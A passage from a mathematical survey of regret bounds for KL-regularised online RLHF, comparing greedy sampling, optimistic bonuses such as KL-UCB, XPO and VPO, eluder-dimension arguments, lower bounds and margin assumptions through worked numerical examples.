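The variance here is over responses that π_s generates for one prompt, and the expectation is over prompts. The derivative is zero at s = 0, so there is no first-order loss. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = (η/2) · E[Var_{π_s}(Δ)] for some s between 0 and 1.

In the two-response example with η = 1, a true gap of 1 and an estimated gap of 1.5, the right-hand side lies between 0.019 and 0.025, depending on s. The actual regret is 0.021.

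A variance is never larger than the mean square, so the regret in a round is at most η/2 times the expected squared error. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) derived the bound with η in place of η/2, and later papers use that form.

Earlier proofs did not bound regret by the squared error because they started from a different expression, used by Xiong and colleagues. It contains two first-order terms, E_π*[R − R̂] and E_π̂[R̂ − R]. Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain that these proofs used an exploration bonus to keep the estimated reward above the true reward. This makes the first term negative, so the proofs dropped it and bounded only the second. In the example, the two terms are −0.366 and 0.409, which nearly cancel, but keeping only the second gives a bound of 0.409 on a regret of 0.021. If the error shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05,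 that bound falls to 0.037, while the regret falls to 0.00024.

### From squared error to log T

The average of t independent noisy scores has a squared error of about 1/t times the variance of one score. Something similar holds when the learner fits a whole reward function. Wang and colleagues consider a learner that observes noisy reward scores and picks the best-fitting function from N candidates, one of which is the true reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, in every round t, the expected squared errors of the current fit under all t − 1 earlier policies add up to at most

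72 log(2NT³/δ).

The total squared error stays almost constant as data accumulate, so the average over earlier policies falls roughly as 1/t. The bound grows with the number of candidates, N, because noise is more likely to make at least one wrong candidate fit the data well. If no candidate matches the true reward, the average squared error generally levels off above zero, and the regret grows linearly.

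Ordinary regret can grow in proportion to the error in the fitted scores, rather than to its square. The best policy puts all its probability on one response, and each 1% moved to a response that is worse by 0.5 adds 0.005 to the regret. If every fitted score is within e of the truth, the top-ranked response may be worse than the best one by as much as 2e. If e shrinks like 1/√t, the worst-case losses add up to a multiple of √T. Over 10,000 rounds, the sum of 1/√t is about 199, while the sum of its square, 1/t, is about 9.8.

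The squared-error bound doesn't depend on which response is best or by how much, so it has none of the 1/gap factors that appear in logarithmic bounds on ordinary regret.

Some papers report sample complexity instead of regret, meaning the number of rounds a learner needs before its policy falls short of the optimum by at most ε. A regret of √T over T rounds means an average shortfall of 1/√T, which corresponds to a sample complexity of about 1/ε². Logarithmic regret corresponds to about 1/ε. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, √T regret corresponds to 10,000 rounds and logarithmic regret to 100.

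### Why greedy sampling still collects useful data

The fitted reward is accurate, on average, for responses that earlier policies generated. But the regret depends on how accurate the fitted reward is for responses from π_s, a policy between the learner's current policy and the soft optimum.

Wu and colleagues show that every Gibbs policy with rewards between 0 and 1 gives each response a probability within a factor of e^η of its probability under the reference policy π₀. Any two such policies therefore give the same response probabilities that differ by a factor of at most e^(2η). As a result, the learner keeps trying every response that π₀ can give, even after a bad result.

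This is where e^(2η) enters the regret bound. An expected squared error under π_s is at most e^(2η) times the same error under any earlier policy. Averaging over the earlier policies gives

expected squared error in round t ≤ 72 e^(2η) log(2NT³/δ) / (t − 1).

Wang and colleagues add these up over T rounds and multiply by η, which gives a regret bound of order

η e^(2η) · log T · log(NT/δ).

The second logarithm also contains T, so strictly speaking the bound grows like log²T. The authors call it polylogarithmic.

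If there are only two responses, equally likely under the reference policy, the probabilities that two Gibbs policies give a response differ by a factor of at most e^η. The factor approaches the full e^(2η) for a rare response when one policy's reward estimate favours that response and the other's favours all the others. That factor is 7.4 at η = 1, 403 at η = 3 and about 485 million at η = 10.

Greedy sampling can do badly when η is large. Suppose the reference policy picks each of two responses half the time. Response A earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0, while B always earns 0.5. After one try of each, there is a 10% chance that A has earned 0, in which case the learner estimates the rewards as 0 and 0.5. At η = 1 it still chooses A 38% of the time and soon corrects the mistake. At η = 20 it chooses A with probability 0.000045, so it takes about 22,000 rounds on average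 to try A again. It loses about 0.4 in each of these rounds, or roughly 8,800 in total. The delay in this example grows like e^(η/2), so some exponential dependence on η is unavoidable for greedy sampling, though perhaps not as much as e^(2η).

Responses that the reference policy rarely gives are also rare in the data, but this adds little to KL-regularised regret when η is small. In the earlier example with 1,000 responses and η = 1, 1,000 rounds without finding the good response add only 0.7 to the regret.

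The argument requires the fitted reward to be bounded. If annotators have compared A and B three times and preferred A each time, maximum likelihood without a limit on the rewards pushes the estimated reward gap to infinity, and the Gibbs policy stops producing B. Zhao and colleagues (2024) note that a developer can clip the output of a separate reward model, but that direct methods such as DPO have no such built-in limit. The regret bounds for greedy sampling therefore cover DPO only if the developer restricts the policies DPO can choose from.

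The constants in the proof are also very loose, so the bound establishes how fast regret grows but gives little indication of how large it will be. With η = 1, five candidate reward functions and a 5% failure probability, the variance formula limits regret to η/2 per round, or 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. The explicit bound from the proof is about 180,000 over the same rounds, and it doesn't fall below η/2 per round until T reaches about 700,000.

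### The same argument with preferences

Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards for a prompt, but this doesn't affect the variance formula, because adding the same amount to every reward for that prompt leaves the variance unchanged.

To adapt the proof, let ν be the policy that supplies the second response in round i. This is π₀ in the set-up of Wu and colleagues, and the current policy in Kang's. The variance of Δ under π_s is at most its mean squared distance from any fixed number, such as its average under ν. Switching from π_s to the earlier policy π_i adds a factor of e^(2η), and the squared distance from an average is at most the average squared distance. Therefore

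Var_{π_s}(Δ) ≤ e^(2η) · E[ (Δ(a) − Δ(b))² ], with a from π_i and b from ν.

The right-hand side measures the error in reward differences for the kind of pair the annotator saw in round i, and the learner can reduce this error by collecting comparisons.

Learning from preferences rather than reward scores adds a constant factor. The annotator's choices reveal probabilities, and the Bradley–Terry curve flattens at large reward differences, so a small error in the probability there means a large error in the reward. If rewards range from 0 to B, the number of samples that Zhao and colleagues (2024) require grows by a factor of e^B. For rewards between 0 and 1, this factor is constant, and Wang and colleagues obtain the same order of regret for Bradley–Terry comparisons as for reward scores.

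Wu and colleagues state their bound for greedy sampling from comparisons with a factor of e^η, but Ji and colleagues quote it with a factor of ηe^(2η). Wang and colleagues also find ηe^(2η) when they trace η through the proof. At η = 3, the first factor is about 20 and the second is about 1,210.

### Optimism and the eluder dimension

A learner can avoid the factor e^(2η) by using an exploration bonus. Zhao and colleagues (2025) use a bonus large enough that, with high probability, the estimated reward plus the bonus is never below the true reward. They show that the expected squared error is then largest at s = 1, under the learner's current policy. This policy also generates the next response, so the proof doesn't have to infer accuracy under one policy from accuracy under another.

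The proof instead has to limit how often the current policy can generate responses the learner is still very uncertain about. Theorists measure this with the eluder dimension, which is roughly the number of times in T rounds that candidate reward functions can disagree on a new response after agreeing on all the earlier ones.

More exactly, the uncertainty of a new response is the largest ratio, over all pairs of candidate reward functions, of their difference on that response to √(λ + S). Here S is the sum of the pair's squared differences on earlier responses, and λ is a small positive constant. The eluder dimension d is the largest possible sum of squared uncertainties over T rounds, with each term capped at 1. It is of order K log T for K responses with unrelated rewards, but can be far larger for a very flexible class of functions.

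Zhao and colleagues (2025) obtain a regret bound of order ηd log(NT/δ). They extend it to tasks with H successive decisions by replacing the optimal policy with the learner's policy one step at a time. Each replacement resembles a single-decision problem, and the bound gains a factor of H².

Wu and colleagues removed the bonus but kept the eluder dimension, d. Wang and colleagues removed both, so their bound for greedy sampling has e^(2η) log T in place of d. At T = 10,000, this factor is about 68 for η = 1, 3,700 for η = 3 and 4.5 billion for η = 10. Ignoring constants, the greedy bound is better at η = 1 if d is above about 68, but the optimistic bound is almost certainly better at η = 10. These are upper bounds, so the algorithm with the larger bound may still have less regret.

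### Buying coverage first

Zhao and colleagues (2024) had earlier avoided both the exploration bonus and the exponential factor with a two-stage learner. The learner first collects m responses from the reference policy, fits a reward and computes the Gibbs policy. It then collects n more responses from this policy and refits the reward on all the data.

The first stage has to make the fitted reward accurate to within 1/η for every prompt and response. Any Gibbs policy between the soft optimum and the final policy then differs from the second-stage policy by a factor of at most e⁴, so a constant of about 55 replaces e^(2η).

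This result requires an assumption about coverage. Let D² be the largest squared difference between two candidate rewards on any single response, relative to their average squared difference on responses from π₀. (The full definition also allows for a shift in each prompt's overall reward level.) If D² is small, a reward estimate that is accurate on typical responses is accurate on all of them. The first stage then needs a number of samples proportional to η²D², and the second a number proportional to η/ε. Coverage affects only the first stage, so D² doesn't multiply the η/ε term, which dominates when the policy must be very accurate.

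With 1,000 equally likely responses and unrelated rewards, D² is 1,000. For a language model that gives some response with probability e^(−100), D² could be as large as e^100, unless the candidate rewards are related so that one response gives information about others. Zhao and colleagues dropped this assumption in a 2025 paper, but they needed a bonus and the eluder dimension to do so.

### The bounds side by side

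In the table below, N is the number of candidate rewards and d is the eluder dimension. The bounds leave out constants and the failure probability δ. All the results assume bounded rewards. All except the K-armed bandit result also assume that the class of candidates contains the true reward.

| Work | Feedback | How the learner samples | Further assumption | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (2024) | Reward | From π₀, then from a fitted Gibbs policy | Good coverage by π₀ (small D) | (η²D² + η/ε) log N samples |
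| Zhao and colleagues (2025) | Reward | With a bonus | Small d | Regret ηd log(NT) |
| Ji and colleagues, March 2026 | Reward | With a bonus | K responses, no prompts | Regret ηK log²T for η up to √(T/K), about √(KT) beyond |
| Wang and colleagues, September 2026 | Reward | Greedily | None | Regret ηe^(2η) log T log(NT) |
| Xiong and colleagues, 2023 | Preference | Second response from a policy chosen for uncertainty | Reward linear in p features | p²/ε² samples |
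| Zhao and colleagues (2024) | Preference | From π₀, then from a fitted Gibbs policy | Good coverage by π₀ (small D) | e^B (η²D² + η/ε) log N samples |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | Preference | Greedily, second response from π₀ | Small d | Regret ηe^(2η) d log(NT) |
| Wang and colleagues, September 2026 | Preference | Greedily, second response from π₀ | None | Regret ηe^(2η) log T log(NT) |

The figure for Xiong and colleagues comes from the comparison in Zhao and colleagues (2025), which omits a further factor of e^η. The preference rows are all for the Bradley–Terry model. Wu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also give bounds for general preferences.

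Ji and colleagues note that with K responses and unrelated rewards, d and log N are both of order K log T, so the 2025 bound of Zhao and colleagues becomes ηK² log²T. The same substitution turns the reward-feedback bound of Wang and colleagues into ηe^(2η)K log²T. A bound without eluder dimension therefore still depends on the size of the problem, because log N grows with K.

Ji and colleagues reduce the bound to ηK log²T by keeping a separate count for each response. After n tries of a response, its squared error is about 1/n times a logarithmic factor, which makes the guarantee hold for every response in every round. Summing 1/n over all the tries of one response gives at most about log T, so the total for K responses is at most about K log T. The logarithmic factor in the squared error accounts for the second logarithm in the bound.

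### Two regimes

If every fitted reward is within e of the truth, the regret in a round is at most ηe²/2. It is also at most 2e, by the older first-order argument, so the squared-error bound is tighter only when e is below 4/η.

If the learner tries K responses about equally often, each has about t/K observations after t rounds, so a typical error is √(K/t). This error falls below 1/η after about η²K rounds. Until then, the first-order argument gives the better bound. That bound adds 1/√n over about T/K tries of each of the K responses, which gives a total of order √(KT).

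Ji and colleagues' bound of about ηK log²T holds for η up to √(T/K). For larger η, the same algorithm's regret is at most of order √(KT log T), up to logarithms of K and 1/δ, and this bound does not depend on η.

For a fixed η, the logarithmic bound therefore becomes the tighter bound only after about η²K rounds, or 100,000 rounds when K = 10 and η = 100. Over a shorter run, KL-regularised regret may grow much like ordinary regret.

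### Lower bounds

Ji and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better. With K responses and η at most √(T/K), every algorithm has regret of at least order ηK log(T/(η²K)) on some problem.

The lower-bound proof reverses the squared-error argument. Suppose the reference policy is uniform and half of the responses have rewards that are a small amount g above or below 1/2. If g is about √(K/t), the learner cannot reliably tell after t rounds which of these rewards are above 1/2 and which are below. Every near-optimal policy gives each response a probability of about 1/K, so each mistake adds about ηg²/K to that round's regret. The learner makes on the order of K mistakes, which together add about ηg², or ηK/t. Summing this from round η²K to round T gives the lower bound.

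This sketch uses a different g in each round, but a real problem has fixed rewards. The full proof therefore draws the rewards from a continuous range, so that some of them are hard to tell apart at every stage.

Ji and colleagues summarise the result as ηK log T, which is accurate when η is fixed and T is very large. The lower bound is much weaker when η is close to √(T/K), the boundary between the regimes. With K = 10, η = 100 and T = 1,000,000, the logarithm in the lower bound is log 10 = 2.3 rather than log T = 13.8. Even far from the boundary, the upper bound has one more factor of log T than the lower bound. Ji and colleagues suspect that this extra factor comes from requiring the upper bound to hold with high probability, and that an analysis of expected regret might remove it. When η is at least √(T/K), their lower bound is of order √(KT), up to a factor of log K.

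These results are for reward scores. For preferences, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove that, for small enough ε, some problems require at least order η log N/ε comparisons, even with good coverage. They prove the same lower bound for reward scores, so the 1/ε rate is the best possible in general in both settings. Wang and colleagues also have an optimistic algorithm for Bradley–Terry comparisons, whose regret is at most about the smaller of ηd and √(dT). This suggests the same two regimes, although they don't prove a matching lower bound on regret.

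For a fixed η, the lower bound of Ji and colleagues applies to every algorithm, with or without an exploration bonus, so logarithmic growth is not specific to greedy sampling. No learner can guarantee that regret stays below a fixed limit on all K-armed problems. The need to estimate the rewards ever more precisely is enough to keep the worst-case regret growing.

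## How does the criterion treat deliberate exploration?

A preference learner can explore deliberately in two ways. It can add a bonus to the scores of uncertain responses so that its policy produces them more often, or it can leave its main policy unchanged and sample the second response in each comparison from a separate exploring policy. KL-regularised regret always includes the loss caused by a bonus, but it includes the loss caused by a separate exploring policy only if the definition counts both policies.

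### A bonus acts like an error in the reward

Write the fitted reward as R + e, where e is the estimation error for each response, and let b be the bonus. The learner deploys the Gibbs policy of R + e + b. The variance formula from the previous section holds for any gap Δ between the scores the learner uses and the true reward, so it also holds for Δ = e + b:

regret in the round = (η/2) · E[Var_{π_s}(e + b)],

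where π_s is a Gibbs policy somewhere between the soft optimum and the learner's policy. If e + b is small, π_s is close to π*, and using π* instead changes the result only by terms of order η²(e + b)³. Expanding the variance of the sum then gives

regret in the round ≈ (η/2) · E[ Var(e) + 2 Cov(e, b) + Var(b) ],

with all three terms computed under π*. This is an elementary consequence of the variance formula rather than a published theorem.

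Var(e) gives the regret of a greedy learner with the same estimates, and Var(b) gives the regret of a learner that adds the bonus to the exact reward. A bonus that is the same for every response adds no regret, because it doesn't change the policy.

The covariance prevents a clean split between the two costs. The table shows the approximate regret for different bonuses in the two-response example, with η = 1, a true gap of 1, and a learner that underestimates the gap by 0.3. Each bonus is the better response's bonus minus the worse one's.

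| Bonus difference | From Var(e) | From the covariance | From Var(b) | Regret in the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0088 | 0 | 0 | 0.0088 |
| +0.1 | 0.0088 | −0.0059 | 0.0010 | 0.0039 |
| +0.3 | 0.0088 | −0.0177 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 0.0088 | 0.0177 | 0.0088 | 0.0354 |

A bonus of +0.3 cancels the error, so the regret is zero, even though the variance of either the error or the bonus alone would produce a regret of 0.0088. Splitting the covariance equally between learning and exploration would give exploration a negative share of the regret when the bonus is +0.1.

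Averaging over many runs removes the covariance only if the estimation errors e average to zero for any given bonus b. They do if the learner decides in advance how often to try each response. A learner that adapts to its results tries a response less often after a run of bad luck, so the response keeps both its low estimate and its large bonus. As a result, e and b tend to have opposite signs, and the bonus corrects part of the error.

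Even without the covariance, Var(e) and Var(b) would depend on each other over time. Bonuses in the first 500 rounds affect which data the learner has in round 501, and therefore Var(e) in that round. A learner that dropped the bonus would eliminate Var(b) now but might have a larger Var(e) for many rounds afterwards.

Kang's April claim was therefore close to true. The criterion does mix learning cost with exploration cost, if exploration means deliberately moving the policy away from the Gibbs policy of the current estimate.

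### KL-UCB: exploration with a bonus

KL-UCB is the optimistic method that Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025. The initials UCB stand for "upper confidence bound", the highest reward that is still plausible given the data. Ji and colleagues use a version for K responses, no prompts and noisy reward scores. In each round, the learner does the following:

1. It counts how often it has tried each response, N(a), and averages the rewards it observed.
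2. It computes a bonus b(a) = √(2 log(TK/δ) / N(a)), treating an untried response as if N(a) were 1.
3. It adds the bonus to the average and limits the resulting score to the range from 0 to 1.
4. It samples a response from the Gibbs policy of these scores.

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every average differs from the true reward by at most its bonus in every round, so no score falls below the true reward. In the original version, the bonus depends on how much the candidate reward functions differ.

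At first the bonus is far larger than the rewards. With T = 10,000, two responses and δ = 0.05, it is 5.1 after one try and falls below 1 only at the 26th. Until about then, a response's score stays at its maximum of 1. When every score is 1, the Gibbs policy equals the reference policy π₀, so KL-UCB begins by sampling from π₀.

Later in learning, the regret added by the bonuses depends on how uneven they are. Suppose η = 1, the reference policy is uniform, and the learner has tried one response, with reward 0.7, 600 times and another, with reward 0.3, 400 times. Their bonuses are 0.207 and 0.254, which nearly cancel. The difference adds only about 0.00026 to the round's regret, less than the 0.0005 from estimation error if the noise has variance 1.

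If the rewards are instead 1 and 0, the bonus causes much more regret because of the limit on scores. The better response is already at the limit, so its bonus has no effect, while the worse response gets its full bonus. After 500 and 300 tries, the worse response has a bonus of 0.29, and the regret is about 0.009 per round. A greedy learner with the same data would have regret of at most about 0.0005 per round.

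Ji and colleagues bound the regret from estimation error and from the exploration bonus together. When every average is within its bonus b of the true reward, the score exceeds the true reward by at most 2b, so the squared error is at most 4b², or 8 log(TK/δ)/N(a). They sum this bound over the rounds. Because they use the mean square instead of the variance, their bound also includes the part of the bonus that all responses share. In the example with rewards 0.7 and 0.3, the mean squared bonus is 0.052, about 200 times the regret the bonus causes.

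Summing 1/N(a) over the responses the learner actually draws gives about K log T. But the regret depends on the average of 1/N(a) over every response the policy could have drawn. A standard concentration inequality allows the two sums to differ by about √T, which is much larger than log T. The difference varies little when the sum itself is small, so Ji and colleagues use a technique they call "peeling", which applies a sharper inequality at about log₂T possible sizes of the sum (1, 2, 4 and so on) and uses the one that matches its actual size. The difference is then at most about the square root of the sum, so the total stays logarithmic.

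### Greedy sampling has no bonus to pay for

A greedy learner's regret comes only from Var(e). But when the penalty is weak, the learner may almost stop giving a response that it underestimates, so its error on that response shrinks slowly. If the soft optimum still gives the response often, this error adds a lot to Var(e).

Wang and colleagues describe this trade-off by comparing upper bounds. For reward scores and Bradley–Terry comparisons, greedy sampling has the better bound at η = 1 and T = 10,000 if the eluder dimension exceeds about 68, as in the previous section. For general preferences, which need not fit a reward function, e^(3η) replaces e^(2η) and the threshold rises to about 185, so greedy sampling has the better bound in fewer problems.

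They also compared greedy sampling with KL-UCB in a small simulation with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. They ran each method for 5,000 rounds at ten values of η from 0.5 to 2,000, averaging ten runs at each value. Greedy sampling had much lower regret at small and moderate η, but KL-UCB had lower regret at large η. This supports the direction of the trade-off but not the exact threshold, because the bounds leave out constants and a simulation with five candidate functions is weak evidence about large classes.

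Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that greedy sampling can also fail at large η when it learns from comparisons. They study online DPO with both responses drawn from the current policy, as in Kang's loop, on problems with only two possible responses and any η above about 5.5. For some reference policy, with constant probability, every policy the learner produces in the first ½e^(η/8) rounds falls short of the optimum by at least 1/8. The reference policy rarely gives the better response, so the learner may not see it in those rounds.

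The result covers only about 260 rounds at η = 50, but about 134,000 at η = 100. Regret grows linearly over these rounds. This is compatible with the logarithmic bounds for greedy sampling, because their factor of e^(2η) is large enough to allow linear growth early on.

### A second policy can explore without being counted

Each comparison needs two responses, so a preference learner can exploit with one and explore with the other. Xiong and colleagues call the two policies the main agent and the enhancer. The main agent is greedy: it follows the Gibbs policy of the maximum-likelihood reward, with no bonus. The enhancer looks for a policy π′ whose reward relative to the main agent's is as uncertain as possible, subject to

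(1/η) E[KL(π′‖π_main)] ≤ Γ(π_main, π′).

The left-hand side measures how far the enhancer moves from the main agent. Γ measures how uncertain the learner is about the difference in reward between the two policies. The enhancer may therefore move further away only if it can learn enough by doing so.

Xiong and colleagues explain that this arrangement leaves them free to choose the enhancer, since they do not have to worry about its sub-optimality. That is true for main-policy regret, but not for averaged regret:

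main-policy regret = Σ_t [ J(π*) − J(π_main) ]

averaged regret = Σ_t [ J(π*) − ½J(π_main) − ½J(π_enhancer) ].

The two can be very different. In the two-response example with η = 1 and a true gap of 1, suppose the first response comes from the greedy policy and the second from one of three sources. One source deliberately gives the worse response every time, which loses 1.31 per round in KL-regularised value. The regrets below cover rounds 1,001 to 10,000 and use the large-sample approximation from earlier.

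| Source of the second response | Rounds in which the responses differ | Main-policy regret | Averaged regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 39% | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Reference policy | 50% | 2.3 | about 540 |
| Always the worse response | 73% | 1.6 | about 5,900 |

A comparison is informative only when the two responses differ. They differ most often with the bad second policy, because the greedy policy usually gives the better response. The bad second policy therefore produces the lowest main-policy regret of the three, but by far the highest averaged regret. Someone who looked only at main-policy regret would conclude that it was the best way to explore.

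The constraint on the enhancer rules out such extreme behaviour in the long run. As data accumulate, Γ shrinks and the enhancer has to stay closer to the main agent. Xiong and colleagues use this to bound both kinds of regret, in three steps:

- The soft optimum satisfies the constraint in every round with high probability, so the enhancer could have chosen it. The enhancer's actual choice is therefore at least as uncertain relative to the main agent as the soft optimum is.
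- The main agent's shortfall is at most its uncertainty relative to the soft optimum, and so at most its uncertainty relative to the enhancer. Comparing the two policies' responses is exactly what reduces this uncertainty.
- The enhancer falls short of the main agent by at most 2Γ. Half of this comes from the reward error and half from the KL constraint.

For a reward that is linear in a fixed number of features, both regrets grow at most in proportion to the number of features times √T, up to logarithmic factors. Averaging over both policies therefore doesn't change the growth rate for this algorithm.

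Developers can't compute Γ exactly for a neural network, so they use substitutes. Xiong and colleagues describe how the Claude team paired models from different stages of training, while the LLaMA 2 team also varied the sampling temperature. Another option is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the main policy and keeps the one with the highest estimated reward. Its divergence from the main policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.20 for n = 8. By the KL identity, once the main policy has reached the soft optimum, best-of-8 sampling has regret of at most 1.20/η per round. At η = 10, the value in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, that adds at most 0.06 per round to averaged regret and leaves main-policy regret unchanged.

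The better definition depends on who reads the second response. If only paid annotators see it, a bad response does little harm and the main expense is paying for the comparison, so there is a good case for leaving the second response out of the regret. If a chatbot shows users two answers and asks which they prefer, both answers are part of the service, and averaged regret is more appropriate.

### XPO: optimism inside the DPO loss

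Xie and colleagues propose a way to explore without computing a separate bonus. Their method, XPO, takes one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy. It then minimises the usual DPO loss plus an extra term,

α Σ_i log π(ã_i|x_i),

where ã_i is the response that the reference policy gave in round i and α sets the amount of optimism. The term favours policies that make these responses less likely, and so leaves more probability for responses that the reference policy seldom gives.

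This counts as optimism because of the formula behind DPO. For the Gibbs policy π of any reward R, the best achievable value at a prompt equals R(x,a) − (1/η) log[π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)] for every response a. If a response from the reference policy keeps the same reward but becomes less likely under π, the implied best value must rise. XPO therefore favours policies that fit the comparisons well and imply a high best achievable value.

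The main guarantee is a sample complexity bound for the single policy the learner returns, which is the best of those it has produced. To bring that policy's shortfall in KL-regularised value down to ε, the learner needs on the order of C log|Π| / ε² rounds, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. Further factors depend on the range of rewards and on how far the candidate policies may depart from π₀. The coverability C is the smallest number for which some single distribution gives every response at least 1/C of the probability that any candidate policy gives it. With two responses, C is at most 2 even if the reference policy hardly ever gives one of them, because an even split always meets this condition.

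The theorem has no factor exponential in η, so XPO avoids the exponentially long wait that Xie and colleagues prove for online DPO. They can also get a guarantee for ordinary reward by letting η grow with the number of rounds. They prove the theorem by bounding the average shortfall of the current policies, which is enough because the best policy is at least as good as the average one. This average is main-policy regret divided by T, so it doesn't count the responses from the reference policy.

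XPO's guarantee depends exponentially on the range of the rewards. If rewards go from 0 to B, the required number of rounds contains a factor of e^(4B). Xie and colleagues regard exponential dependence on B as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model.

SE-POPO, a 2025 method by Mingyu Chen and colleagues, reduces this dependence to polynomial. The learner is optimistic about a response's probability of winning a comparison, not about its reward. It also periodically replaces the policy that supplies the second response with a better one it has learned, because comparisons between responses of similar quality are less predictable and so more informative. The main guarantee is again a sample complexity, not a bound on regret over the whole run.

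### When optimistic methods explore the wrong thing

Optimism can fail if the learner is uncertain about one pair of responses but keeps comparing another. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves that this can happen with VPO, a method by Cen and colleagues. Preference data do not determine the overall level of the rewards, so VPO measures a policy's reward relative to the average under a fixed "calibration policy". It favours reward functions that make the best achievable value high on this scale, and draws both responses from the resulting policy.

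The example has three responses with rewards 1, 0 and 0. The reference policy and the learner's first policy are both uniform, while the calibration policy gives the best response more than half the time. With probability 4/9, the first comparison does not include the best response. The learner then has no data on how the best response compares with the other two, and its optimism selects the most favourable case, in which at least one of the other two is far better than the response the calibration policy usually gives, which is the best one. The learner therefore assigns the best response the lowest possible reward and almost never gives it. Further comparisons between the two inferior responses cannot correct this.

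Li and Yan show that if rewards may range from 0 to B and ηB is at least 3, then with probability at least 0.16 the learner falls short by at least 1/2 in every round from the second up to round ½e^(ηB). At B = 1 and η = 10, this means about 11,000 rounds and a regret of about 5,500. The result holds for any amount of optimism, but only if the calibration policy favours the best response. It doesn't cover calibrating to the uniform reference policy, which is the more obvious choice in this example.

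Taking the second response from the reference policy, as XPO does, solves this problem but can create another. In a second example, three responses have rewards 0, B and B − 2, and the reference policy gives each of the two good ones with probability 1/κ. The learner keeps comparing good responses with the bad one, and the good ones nearly always win, so it cannot tell which of them is better. With probability at least 1/64, it falls short by at least 0.01 in every round from the second up to the smaller of κ and ½e^B. Li and Yan prove this for η of at least 1 and κ between 4 and e^(ηB).

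This second result is weaker. With B = 10 and κ = 10,000, it gives a regret of only about 100 over 10,000 rounds, in one run out of 64. With B = 2, the smallest range that allows the example, it covers fewer than four rounds. It is consistent with the guarantee for XPO, which already contains a factor exponential in B, but it suggests that this exponential dependence comes partly from using a fixed opponent and not only from a loose bound in the proof.

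Li and Yan therefore let the calibration policy change. In each round, their learner compares a response from its current policy with one from its previous policy. It then refits the reward, favouring reward functions under which some new policy would be much better than the current one. The next round compares these two policies, so the learner gets data on the difference it was optimistic about.

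The criterion sums J(π*) − J(π_t) over rounds, counting only the current policy's shortfall. This omits almost nothing here, because the second response comes from the previous round's policy, whose shortfall was already counted in that round. Averaging over both policies would change the total only by half the difference between the first and last policies' shortfalls.

For K responses and no prompts, they prove a regret bound of order

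T^((1+η)/(1+2η)),

multiplied by factors that are polynomial in K and in the range of the rewards. There is also a factor of κ^(1/η), where κ now measures how strongly the reference policy may favour a response over one that people clearly prefer. The exponent is 2/3 at η = 1 and 0.52 at η = 10. It approaches 1 as η approaches 0, so the bound is worst under a strong penalty, where greedy sampling has its best bounds.

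Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential factors in RLHF requires accepting a slower rate in T. A later bound by Wang and colleagues, for an optimistic learner with Bradley–Terry comparisons, limits the scope of this conjecture. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound avoids both the exponential factor in η and the slower rate. However, it counts only the first policy's regret, and because it fixes the range of rewards, it leaves open whether the conjecture holds for dependence on B.

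## How much of the contrast depends on the margin assumption?

Kang proves that the temperature-zero regret of greedy online RLHF stays below a fixed limit however many rounds are run, whereas the known bounds on its KL-regularised regret grow logarithmically. The proof requires a best-response margin. At almost every prompt, the best response must beat, by at least a fixed amount Δ, every other response the reference policy can give. This must hold under the true reward and under every other candidate reward the learner might fit. The logarithmic bounds on KL-regularised regret don't require a margin.

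Kang does not spell out what this condition implies for the comparison, but most of the consequences take only a few lines to derive.

### A connected class leaves nothing to learn

If two candidate rewards differ by less than Δ/2 on every response, moving from one to the other shrinks the best response's lead by less than Δ, so that response remains the best. Kang uses this to show that the class of candidate rewards has only finitely many best-response rules, where a rule names one response for each prompt. The theorem also assumes that the class is compact, so finitely many balls of radius Δ/8 cover it, and all candidates in one ball share a rule.

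If the class is connected, meaning that a continuous path joins any two candidates, each path can be divided into steps shorter than Δ/2. No step changes the best response to any prompt, so all candidates have the same best responses, and the learner could identify them before seeing any comparisons. It can lose reward only in the first round, when the fitted reward is zero and may lie outside the class.

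Many standard classes are connected. Kang shows that linear and neural reward models meet the theorem's other condition, that the class is compact and its rewards are continuous, if their parameters range over a closed and bounded set. When that set is a box or a ball, the class is connected, and adding the margin makes the learning problem trivial. (If the parameters of a linear model can all be zero, the margin fails outright, because the zero reward ties every response.)

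The theorem is therefore non-trivial only for classes that fall into separate groups, such as the class in which the reward gap between two responses lies either between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1. The learner soon finds the right interval, but its KL-regularised regret keeps growing while it estimates where in that interval the gap lies.

A similar argument applies to prompts. If prompts form a continuum, rewards vary smoothly with the prompt and there are finitely many responses, then a margin at every prompt means that the same response is best for all prompts. This seems to be the case in Kang's simulation, where prompts are lists of five numbers between 0 and 1 and the reward is linear in those numbers. Over 20,000 randomly drawn prompts, the smallest gap between the top two of six responses is 0.27 and the average is 1.90. If the best response changed anywhere well inside the prompt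 space, some of those prompts would almost certainly be close to where it changed and have a far smaller gap.

### In a finite class, both regrets are bounded

Kang also proves a result without a margin, for a finite class of M preference models. The chance that a particular wrong model still fits best after t comparisons is at most e^(−κt), where κ depends on η and on how differently the wrong and correct models predict the annotator's choices. Kang applies this bound to the wrong models that would pick an inferior response.

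The same calculation applies to any model that predicts different choices, including one with the right best response but the wrong gap. The expected number of rounds in which the learner fits any wrong model is therefore finite. In all other rounds it deploys the soft optimum exactly, so its KL-regularised regret is also bounded.

Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, η = 1, the true gap is 1, and the only other candidate gap is 1.5. The bound then allows about 620 rounds in which the learner fits the wrong gap, each with a regret of 0.021. Adding 0.12 for the first round gives a KL-regularised regret of at most 13, however many rounds follow.

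So the growth rates do not differ for a finite class, and for a connected class with a margin they differ only because the learner does not have to find the best response.

### Small gaps reverse the comparison

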